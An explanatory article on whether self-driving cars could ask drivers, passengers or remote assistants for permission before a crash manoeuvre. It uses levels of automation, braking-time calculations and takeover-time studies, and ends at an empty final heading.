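# Can a self-driving car ask permission in an emergency? Time limits on human consultation before a crash

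## What would it mean for a car to ask permission in an emergency?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task for some period, without a person watching the road. Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver stays responsible and must keep watching. With either system, the car's computer may detect a coming collision before any person does. It could then act at once, or ask a person to decide and wait for a reply. Waiting keeps a person in charge of a decision that may lead to someone's death, but it uses up time in which the car could be braking or steering.

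A self-driving car is travelling along a wet two-lane street at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Full braking may or may not stop the car before it hits her. Swerving left would miss her, but a cyclist is coming the other way in that lane. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) uses a similar case, a pedestrian darting into the road, as an example of an accident that some cars will be unable to avoid. He adds that hard braking can itself be dangerous on a wet surface or with a vehicle close behind.

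An unavoidable-crash dilemma is a situation in which every available manoeuvre risks harm to someone and the choice decides who bears it. In the street case, the car could ask permission to brake in a straight line or to swerve. Braking puts no one new in danger as long as nobody is following closely, so it is hard to see why the car should ask about it. Swerving moves the danger from the pedestrian to the cyclist, so if the car needs permission for anything here, it is for the swerve.

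### Whom could the car ask?

That depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual yardstick is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering body that sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0, no driving automation: the person drives.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system handles either speed or steering.
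- Level 2, partial automation: the system handles both, and the driver must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away but must take over on request.
- Level 4, high automation: the system does all the driving under certain conditions and can bring the car to a safe state if nobody takes over.
- Level 5, full automation: the system does all the driving, with no such limits.

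The levels describe roles, regardless of how people behave in them. SAE still counts a person who stops watching the road at Level 2 as the driver.

She is also the person most likely to be available in a car on sale today. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes carmakers moving from "eyes-off" Level 3 systems to hands-free systems that leave the driver responsible. The Level 3 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, worked only on certain roads in good weather, and made the manufacturer liable. BMW is removing its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Asking a supervising driver for permission is slightly odd, because she already holds decision authority (the right to decide which action the car takes) and can brake or steer whenever she likes.

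A resting driver at Level 3 may be reading when the pedestrian steps out, and he has to find out what is happening before he can say anything useful. A driverless taxi may carry only a passenger, perhaps in the back seat, with no wheel or pedals within reach. Alphabet's Waymo began offering such rides at Level 4 in 2020, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A passenger could press a button or answer aloud, but she could not carry out the manoeuvre herself.

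The remaining candidate is a remote assistant, a company worker outside the car who advises on or approves a driverless car's plans over a data link. The industry is still settling how to train people for this new role. In August 2026, AVSC, an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, published guidance on the qualification, assessment and refresher training of remote assistants, and on the design of their screens (AVSC, 2026). AVSC describes remote assistance as an important support for cars at Levels 4 and 5.

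SAE excludes automatic emergency braking, a common safety system, from its levels of automation because it steps in only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A car at any level may therefore have a system that brakes without asking. At Levels 3 to 5, SAE counts crash avoidance as part of the automated driving system's job, so asking permission would add a step to a task already assigned to the system.

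### Four meanings of permission

People who argue about whether a car should "ask" do not always mean the same thing. They may mean that a person approves an act before it happens, that she has a chance to stop an act that will otherwise go ahead, or that the car tells her about an act she cannot change. They may also mean advance permission, where she approved a crash policy before the journey began, for instance through a setting. These four arrangements need very different amounts of time.

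Engineers have a scale for most of this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they needed a way to describe how much the computer does. Their scale has ten steps. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. (The numbers have no connection with SAE's.) Most writers use a shorter wording that Sheridan published in 1992. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter by a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, reprints it. The steps that matter for permission lie in the middle:

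- At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
- At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
- At level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans".

At level 5, called management by consent, the machine may act only after a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it. Inagaki places the important boundary between these levels because the human keeps final authority at level 5 and below, while from level 6 upwards the machine can act without anyone's approval. His example is Aegis, a naval combat system. In one mode, everything about firing a weapon is automatic except the fire button, which an operator must press. In another, the ship defends itself with no operator involved, because there may be too little time for a person to complete the steps.

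Inagaki and his colleagues later added level 6.5 to the scale. Inagaki (2018) recalls in *自動化レベル*, a short Japanese introduction to levels of automation, that their 1998 work had shown a gap between levels 6 and 7 that mattered in both theory and practice. At level 6.5 the computer "executes automatically after telling the human what it is going to do", without waiting or giving the person a veto.

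The reason for the extra step is clearest in a braking example from *人間と機械の機能分担* (Inagaki, 2004), a Japanese symposium paper on dividing work between people and machines. A car on an expressway detects that the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply. At level 4, the system only tells the driver to brake. At level 6, it also brakes by itself if the driver is slow to respond. At level 6.5, it announces that it is braking as it brakes. At level 7, it brakes first and reports afterwards. Inagaki regards levels 4 and 6 as suited to situations with some time to spare, and levels 6.5 and 7 as suited to those with none. Level 7 can cause what engineers call an automation surprise, in which the car does something abrupt and the driver doesn't know why. The announcement at level 6.5 reduces that risk without delaying the braking.

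The table below applies the four meanings to the swerve in the street case. The last column matters most when time is short, because a person who has not yet understood the question will say nothing.

| Meaning of permission | Step on the scale | What the person hears or does | What silence leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | 5 | "Swerve left?" | The car does not swerve |
| Chance to veto | 6 | "Swerving left unless you press stop" | The car swerves when the interval ends |
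| Notice without a veto | 6.5 or 7 | "Swerving left", as the wheel turns, or a report afterwards | The car swerves in any case |
| Approval before the journey | None | The user chose a crash policy earlier | The car applies the policy |

The scale has no level for advance permission because it describes how a person and a machine interact over a particular action. A car whose policy was approved in advance would still have to operate at some level during the emergency, most likely 6.5 or above.

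These categories are less distinct than the table suggests, partly because a driver can have a veto but no time to use it. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls a system "soft" if the driver can override its action and "hard" if the driver cannot. To override automatic emergency braking, a driver would have to notice what the system was doing, judge it wrong, decide to intervene and then do so, all within a few seconds. Inagaki thinks it may be unrealistic to assume that anyone can, and if nobody can, a soft system is only giving the driver notice.

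A car also need not use the same level of automation for everything. In his 2003 chapter, Inagaki follows earlier researchers in separating four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The same reasoning applies to different manoeuvres. The car in the street case could brake at level 7 and, while slowing, ask permission to swerve at level 5.

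A request to take over driving is easy to confuse with a request for permission, but a person who takes over has to drive, while a person who grants permission only says yes or no as the car keeps driving. *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2016) applies the scale to a car that is about to reach its system's limits. At level 5 the message is "Could you take over control in 10 sec?" At level 6 the system announces that it will switch itself off in ten seconds. A formal request to take over is called a transition demand, and the person's resumption of driving is called a takeover. The paper also describes a car that requests neither permission nor a takeover. When it foresees trouble, it tells the occupants that it is switching to an emergency mode and switches at once, which is level 6.5 again.

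### The claim that there is no time to ask

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, an early paper on the ethics of automated cars, Goodall (2014) argues that a crash leaves so little time that the vehicle has to decide on its own how much risk to accept and how to divide it among the people nearby. He says that driving always involves risk and that an automated vehicle must make these decisions continually. He considers any activity that shifts risk from one person to another an ethical matter.

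Goodall then considers the objection that at Levels 2 and 3 a human is always available to make the ethical decision. (He uses an older American set of levels, which is close enough to SAE's at this point.) He replies that Level 2 drivers do not keep watching. In one test-track study he cites, a quarter of the participants read while the car drove itself. At Level 3 the driver gets a warning, but nobody had specified how long it should be, so Goodall borrows a figure from highway design. American guidelines allow a driver 200 to 400 metres to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 kilometres an hour, or 7 to 14 seconds of travel. The radar of the time could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead. The driver might therefore be unable to assess an emergency and reach an ethical decision in time, in which case the vehicle would keep control and "by default" be responsible for the decision.

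A companion paper, Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), gives a reason why the car cannot simply ask sooner. It describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Sensors often could not distinguish this safe manoeuvre from a near-crash. A car that raised the alarm at every such event would give many false warnings, and its driver would gradually pay less attention to them. Goodall's wording is more cautious here, stating that it "may be unrealistic" to ask a Level 3 driver to take control in the last few seconds before a collision and that a computer will probably stay in charge.

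Lin argues that a car can't always avoid hard ethical choices by braking or handing control back to the human. He cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings, depending on whether they had been doing something like reading or napping. Typical accidents require a reaction within 1 to 2 seconds. Lin concludes that the car must be responsible for the decision when a timely transfer is too much to expect. He also argues that a choice programmed in advance should be held to a stricter moral standard than a driver's reflex.

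Both authors focus mainly on takeover, and neither examines the narrower case of a person who only has to say yes or no.

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar asks who has the right to choose, regardless of the time available. In his example, a car is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar holds that this choice belongs to the user, much as a decision about end-of-life treatment belongs to the patient, and that designers who make it for everyone are being paternalistic. He writes that technical and practical limits will sometimes rule out consulting the user, and that designers should reserve the user's say for choices serious enough to warrant it.

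## How many seconds does an emergency leave for a question?

Goodall and Lin both argue from a shortage of time, and some simple mechanics shows how short it is. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. For a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, it equals d/v. The car cannot spend all of that time waiting for an answer, because it also needs room to stop. Braking at a steady deceleration a, it covers a distance of v²/2a before it comes to rest. At its original speed it would cover the same distance in v/2a seconds. So the time that remains before braking must start is:

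time budget = d/v − v/2a

A time budget is the number of seconds between a question and the last moment when an answer can still help. The formula assumes that the car holds its speed while it waits and that only a complete stop counts as help.

Suppose the pedestrian in the street case steps out 25 metres ahead of the car and stays in its lane. The car is doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the road is dry enough for a deceleration of 8 m/s². Without braking, the car would hit her in 1.8 seconds. To stop in time, it must start braking 0.87 seconds before that point, which leaves about 0.93 seconds for the question, the thinking and the answer. If the car waits 1.0 second before braking, it hits her at 14 km/h. If it waits 1.2 seconds, it hits her at about 28 km/h, and at 1.5 seconds, about 40 km/h. The impact speed rises fastest in the first few hundredths of a second after the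 deadline, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres before it stops.

The car has less time than this to ask, because brakes take a moment to reach full force and the car must first detect the pedestrian. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is also generous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the University of Michigan, uses 7.06 m/s² as the limit on a dry road, which leaves 0.82 seconds. A wet street that allows only 5 m/s² leaves 0.41 seconds. The formula also leaves out the obstacle's movement. A pedestrian may clear the lane in time, while an oncoming car closes the gap faster.

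The danger can keep growing after a person acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined recordings of drivers taking back control from driver assistance on real roads. In 2,031 of these events, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, time to collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after switch-off. Many drivers had touched the pedal or the wheel before the system switched off, so for them the delay between first action and full effect was longer.

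### Would better sensors leave time to ask?

One objection is that a car with good sensors could detect the danger early and ask then. At 50 km/h, a car takes more than seven seconds to reach an obstacle 100 metres away, which is plenty of time for a yes or no answer.

But a car with seven seconds before a collision can brake. Braking is insufficient only when the time to collision falls below v/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration. This threshold is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 130 km/h. Above it, the car can avoid the collision by braking, normally without harming anybody, so it has no dilemma to ask a person about. Below it, the car must either hit the obstacle or swerve, and a person has less than the threshold time to choose. Better sensors mean that fewer cars will reach the threshold, but they don't give more time to a car that has already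 passed it.

The threshold depends heavily on how well the vehicle can brake:

| Vehicle and road | Deceleration | Time to collision below which braking is not enough (v/2a) | Time to stop (v/a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, dry | 8 m/s² | 0.87 s | 1.7 s |
| Car at 50 km/h, wet | 5 m/s² | 1.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Car at 50 km/h, ice | 1 m/s² | 6.9 s | 13.9 s |
| Car at 130 km/h, dry | 8 m/s² | 2.3 s | 4.5 s |
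| Loaded truck at 100 km/h | 3.5 m/s² | 4.0 s | 8.0 s |

The truck's row is based on Goodall's figure of eight seconds for a loaded tractor-trailer to stop from 100 km/h, compared with three for a passenger car. Trucks and icy roads are exceptions to the argument, since several seconds can pass between the moment braking can no longer prevent a crash and the crash itself. Brake failure is another exception, because a car without brakes can use nearly the whole time to collision to decide where to steer. These exceptions are narrower than they look, though, because a car often can't detect how slippery the road is until it starts to brake, and a careful automated driving system should not be doing 50 km/h on ice.

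Oncoming traffic is a harder case for the argument, because a car that has stopped can still be hit. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, draw on a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds in which an oncoming vehicle suddenly steered towards the participant's lane. Drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of the incursion to brake or steer. Most avoided a crash when the other vehicle cut steeply across the lane or only clipped its edge, but most crashed when it came straight at them. All three versions were equally urgent, and the experimenters attribute the difference to uncertainty. When the vehicle came straight at them, drivers could not tell where it would end up, so no escape path looked safe. If the car had asked a person "Swerve left?", that person would have faced the same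 uncertainty and had only seconds to answer, without a good basis for choosing.

Asking early causes a similar problem with pedestrians. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes software that predicts where other road users will be. The range of likely positions is much wider five seconds ahead than half a second ahead. Five seconds before the crash in the street case, the pedestrian was probably still behind the van or standing at the kerb. Most people who stand at a kerb don't walk out in front of a car, so asking about each of them would bring back Goodall's problem of false warnings.

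### Asking while braking

The car could also brake at once and ask about the swerve as it slows. If the distance d is too short for a full stop, a car braking from speed v at deceleration a reaches the obstacle after (v − √(v² − 2ad))/a seconds. That is longer than d/v, the time it would take without braking, but shorter than v/a, the time a full stop would take.

Braking can therefore extend the limit to almost 1.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 130 km/h, but only if the car has nearly stopped by the time it hits. Braking adds less time when the impact is more severe. With the pedestrian 10 metres away at 50 km/h, a car that does not brake hits her in 0.72 seconds, and one that brakes fully hits her in 1.02 seconds, at 21 km/h.

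A car can also lose the chance to steer while it waits for an answer. Moving two metres sideways while accelerating sideways at a steady 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, which leaves about a tenth of a second of the 1.02 seconds in the last example for consulting a human. A real swerve takes longer because the car must first begin to turn. Braking and steering also share the tyres' limited grip, so a car that is braking as hard as it can must ease off before it can swerve.

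Asking about a swerve could be useful when braking can no longer prevent the crash but steering still can. At 50 km/h on a dry road, braking stops being enough 0.87 seconds before impact and steering 0.9 seconds before, so swerving offers little that braking does not. At 130 km/h, braking alone fails at 2.3 seconds, while steering works until 0.9 seconds, so for about 1.4 seconds swerving is the only way to avoid the crash. If grip for steering falls in proportion to grip for braking, this interval at 50 km/h is about a quarter of a second on the wet street and more than four seconds on ice. Schumann and colleagues report the same general pattern from earlier research, in which braking is more practical at low speeds and steering at high speeds.

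### How fast do attentive drivers respond?

Response time runs from the first sign of danger to the moment a person starts to brake or steer. In 2000 Marc Green, a specialist in human reaction times, proposed standard values of 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for something that unexpectedly enters the car's path. Similar benchmarks are still in use. Liu and colleagues grade an automated car's reaction as fast below 0.7 seconds and slow above 1.5.

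*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Waymo, argues that no fixed value for response time can be right, because people respond faster when the situation is more urgent. Across earlier experiments with a braking vehicle ahead, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two vehicles when the braking began explained most of the difference. It is also often unclear when to start measuring. A driver approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake, so she learns nothing new from its brake lights and has no reason to react to them.

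In their alternative, a driver reacts to surprise. She expects other road users to behave in a certain way, such as the car ahead to keep going, and she acts when the evidence against that expectation reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes her react sooner but also make more needless emergency stops. If the car ahead brakes hard, the evidence builds up faster and she reaches the threshold sooner. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues show how a computer can measure the surprise. One of their measures is the negative logarithm of the probability that the software gave, a second earlier, to a road user's actual position. It stays close to zero while a car keeps to its lane and peaks sharply when a car suddenly cuts in.

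To put numbers on this, Engström and colleagues studied 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American project that had recorded people's everyday driving. They kept only unimpaired drivers who were looking at the road. For each event, two analysts marked the first surprising sign and the moment when the danger had become clear. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time, and the best-fitting line was:

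response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The result includes the time it takes the driver to move a foot to the brake and the car to begin slowing. The researchers then tried the formula on four simulator experiments with average response times between 1.04 and 3.16 seconds. It accounted for 62 per cent of the variation, but predicted only 2.36 seconds for the slowest group. Thirty-six events is a small sample, and all of them involved a vehicle ahead.

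With that caution, the formula gives a rough idea of how an attentive driver would do in the street case. If the pedestrian's intention is clear the instant she appears, the driver responds in 0.63 seconds and has 0.3 seconds of the budget left. If it takes more than about 0.64 seconds to become clear, the driver brakes too late to stop. These times don't include a question from the car. A driver asked for permission would still have to recognise the danger before sensibly approving a response, and by then could be pressing the brake.

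### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo uses the response-time formula to set a standard for its own cars. Its reference model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no human drives this well, because everybody looks away from the road at times. Waymo simulates emergencies caused by other road users and requires its system to match or beat NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries in each group of similar scenarios. The test is stricter in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, because Waymo gives NIEON a quicker response there.

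For every scenario, Waymo simulates the NIEON reference driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A human driver has to pick one without knowing how the others would turn out. The benchmark therefore helps to show when a good driver responds, but it leaves out the choice of which maneuver to make, which a car might ask a human about.

Even with that help, the reference driver cannot prevent every collision. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed real fatal collisions and put each model in the position of the driver who had to respond. Across 16 conflicts, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and Waymo's system reduced it by 93 per cent. NIEON made five of the collisions less severe but could not prevent them, and it could neither prevent a sixth nor make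 it less severe. Waymo built both the system and the benchmark, so these figures are better evidence about the time available to a perfectly attentive driver than about how Waymo's cars compare with other makers'.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, ReD ("reference driver"), which also chooses the manoeuvre and accounts for uncertainty about what others will do. It comes from work by Schumann and colleagues. In their worked example, which is close to the speed of the street case, a car doing 54 km/h follows another at a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the leader brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to gather enough evidence to abandon the current plan. Moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, for a total of 1.4 seconds. At very short gaps, the model's response time levels off at about one second.

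In the version of the Leeds experiment where the vehicle came straight on, the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it still crashed in 52 per cent, a reduction of a little over a third.

### How late can a hazard appear?

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 closely resembles the street case. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The only person the car could have consulted was a remote assistant in Michigan, who called the emergency services afterwards.

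Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If both braked at 8 m/s², the car would have started braking only about a quarter of a second before the driver, and would have braked for a little over half a second before impact. Any exchange with a person would have used up that quarter of a second and probably all of the braking time.

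The crash shows that such late appearances can happen at low speed, on a dry road in daylight, to a car with working sensors, but one crash isn't enough to tell how common they are.

### How quickly do automated systems respond?

A self-driving car's software also uses up part of the time available before a crash. Published delays vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *REACT* (2025) gives an average response time of 35 to 50 milliseconds for a single collision-avoidance program. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) gives 277 milliseconds from sensing to command for the complete software of a driverless student racing car at a 2025 competition, compared with 600 to 700 for a typical human driver.

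Wang and Zhou cite studies in which automated vehicles reacted more slowly than human drivers in ordinary car-following. Even a fast computer can respond badly. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in simulations where pedestrians walking along the road suddenly crossed. They gave the software the exact position of every object, which removed the usual sensing delay, and excluded any case that would need braking harder than 7.06 m/s². Autoware still hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of cases. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all five of its test-track runs in the same kind of scenario, and Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems.

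If a car in the street case takes as long as the racing car to detect the pedestrian and react, the time available falls from 0.93 seconds to about 0.65. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* also reports that people who are not elite racing drivers need about 370 milliseconds to press a button when they see a simple signal. That leaves less than 0.3 seconds for the person to read or hear the question, look at the road and decide.

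*LAVQA* (2025) presents a system that asks a human visual questions, such as "Should I turn right?", and estimates how the risk of collision grows while it waits for an answer. In the right-turn scenario, the system detected high risk 0.29 seconds late with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and 0.75 seconds late with a delay of 200 milliseconds. With delays of 300 milliseconds or more, it detected that some risk had begun but did not identify it as high before the collision. The longest delay tested in the merging scenario, 400 milliseconds, is barely longer than a simple button press.

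## Can a driver or passenger give a considered answer in that time?

A person who hears "Swerve left?" has to look up, work out what is happening on the road and what the car could do, choose, and then speak or press a button. A driver who was already watching the road has done some of this before the question comes, unlike someone reading a book. Most of the evidence on how long these steps take comes from experiments on takeovers, in which the driver takes back control from the car. A takeover requires more movement than saying yes or no, but about as much understanding of the situation.

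### How long do takeovers take?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. They measured takeover time from the alert, or from the first sign of danger if there was none, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 averages they collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. Much of this spread comes from differences between tasks. In one experiment, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, participants had a 60-second countdown.

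Mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants had been told to react as fast as they could, and 3.95 seconds when there was little or no danger. Zhang and colleagues think this difference is mostly due to motivation, because people with time to spare check their mirrors and shift in their seats before they take the wheel. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore overstates how long people need, and it doesn't prove on its own that nobody can answer in one second.

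The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the same data is a better guide because it separates the effects of different conditions. Its baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible alert, a driver looking away from the road, and no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
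|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 system, so the driver should be watching | 1.62 s |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users nearby | 2.58 s |
| Alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model. In the fastest combination, a Level 2 driver with no visual task, no traffic nearby and an alert that both sounds and vibrates would take about 1.2 seconds, but in the street case the car has 0.93 seconds before it must brake. A Level 3 driver holding a phone in traffic would take about 3.25 seconds. These are averages, and some people would be faster.

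Drivers spend part of this time moving, which a spoken yes or no would mostly avoid. Zhang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the alert. A person could therefore answer well before she could take over, though she might not know what she was agreeing to.

### Averages and slow responders

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review of 100 articles, finds no agreement on a takeover time that would suit all drivers and situations. In one experiment listed in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The longer time in dense traffic is a problem for a car that asks about swerving, because a swerve raises a moral question only when somebody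 else is nearby.

Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average driver. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, so some drivers need far longer than the mean. The light-traffic group had a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, about one driver in twenty would have needed more than 4.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect crashes to depend on the outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

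Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its particular driver will need to take over and add a margin. More time helps up to a point, but drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), develops the idea with simulator experiments and a model that predicts takeover time partly from the driver's characteristics and spare mental capacity. It deals with takeovers that the car can foresee, such as those for a construction area or the end of a motorway section. Liang leaves out sudden emergencies, such as an obstacle unexpectedly entering the lane, because these need an automated response. The dissertation therefore does not try to give drivers enough time in a case like the pedestrian's.

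### How long does it take to understand a traffic scene?

In a 2013 simulator experiment, drivers looked away from what they were doing about 0.5 seconds after the alert, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite these figures but point out that they are weak evidence of what the driver has understood by each moment.

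Drivers grasp the wheel first because doing so requires almost no knowledge of the traffic. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, possibly because this part of the response is close to a reflex. If drivers had to understand the scene before reaching for the wheel, complicated scenes should have delayed them.

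To measure how long people take to understand a traffic scene, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants recreated its final moment by placing cars on an overhead view of the road and marking each one as slower, faster or equally fast. Participants counted the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 seconds, and placed them more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

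These numbers reflect a higher standard than a yes or no answer requires. A driver can decide whether to swerve without remembering every car on the motorway, and participants learned some things faster. Their accuracy in placing cars from side to side improved between 1 and 3 seconds but not after that, so about 3 seconds were enough to learn which lanes had cars in them. But the safety of a swerve often depends on how fast the vehicle in the next lane is approaching, which participants took longest to learn. They also had some advantages over a driver who has just put down a book, because they were looking at the screen when the clip began and had nothing to do except study the traffic.

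Participants were poor judges of how well they had done. Those who felt they had too little time, or found the task difficult, did not reliably perform worse than the others. If the same holds in a car, a confident yes is weak evidence that the person has seen the cyclist.

In a follow-up experiment that came closer to the permission question, *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people similar clips, some of which ended with a stationary car just ahead. Participants then chose whether to evade left, evade right, only brake or do nothing. In some clips, other cars blocked one or both ways out. Participants reconstructed the scene about as well with a hazard as without one, except after one-second clips, when they did worse with a hazard. The researchers suspect that people kept looking at the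 hazard instead of checking the rear-view mirror.

The experiment also gives some support to the view that people can choose well without being fully aware of the situation, because the link between awareness and correct decisions was only weak to moderate. However, participants had up to five seconds to choose after the clip ended. At that point the imaginary car was travelling at 100 km/h, 19 to 22 metres from the obstacle, and would have hit it in less than 0.8 seconds.

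Simulator studies in which people had to drive point to similar times. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard could appear. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to notice a possible pedestrian as reliably as people who had been driving all along. In another experiment, described by Lu and colleagues (2017), few participants got through a hazardous situation safely with 2 seconds' notice, and many more did with 5 or 8. *Tunneled In* (2017) tested the same three intervals with 30 drivers, who lost automated control abruptly before a curve, and found that drivers busy with another task needed more time.

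### Do simulator results flatter drivers?

Volunteers in these experiments generally know that an alert is coming. Zhang and colleagues found that people took control about one second sooner the second time than the first, and about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the alert. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same participants went through several conditions. A car owner might face such an emergency once in ten years, without any practice. In some experiments, some participants never responded, and the averages leave them out.

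*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found that almost all gave participants a practice drive. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no secondary task, tended to produce shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. Zhang and colleagues found no separate effect of simulator quality, so the shorter times and fewer crashes may be due to the simple scenarios and the lack of a secondary task.

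People may react faster on a road than in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers from road tests by four manufacturers, where the average was 1.14 seconds and the manufacturers' own averages ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But the people at the wheel were supervising test vehicles, and their job was to watch for trouble. Their times are therefore better evidence about an alert Level 2 driver than about somebody who has been reading for half an hour. A Level 3 car would have to ask the person who has been reading, and for that person the simulator averages are probably too short.

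### What about passengers?

Takeover research excludes passengers by definition, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments comparing people who control a car with people who only watch. Lu and colleagues (2017) cite two, with opposite results. In one, people who steered with a keyboard remembered dangerous cars better than people who watched as passengers. In the other, people who were driving noticed hazards more slowly than people who watched a video, perhaps because driving takes some attention.

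In both experiments, the passenger was watching the road. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no reason to watch it, and she may not see much of it from the back seat. She also may not be a driver. Lu and colleagues cite research in which experienced drivers understood traffic sooner than novices, and in their own experiment people who drove more often judged distance and speed more accurately. A passenger would probably need at least as long as a driver to understand the situation, although she would not have to reach for the controls.

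### One second to choose whom to hit

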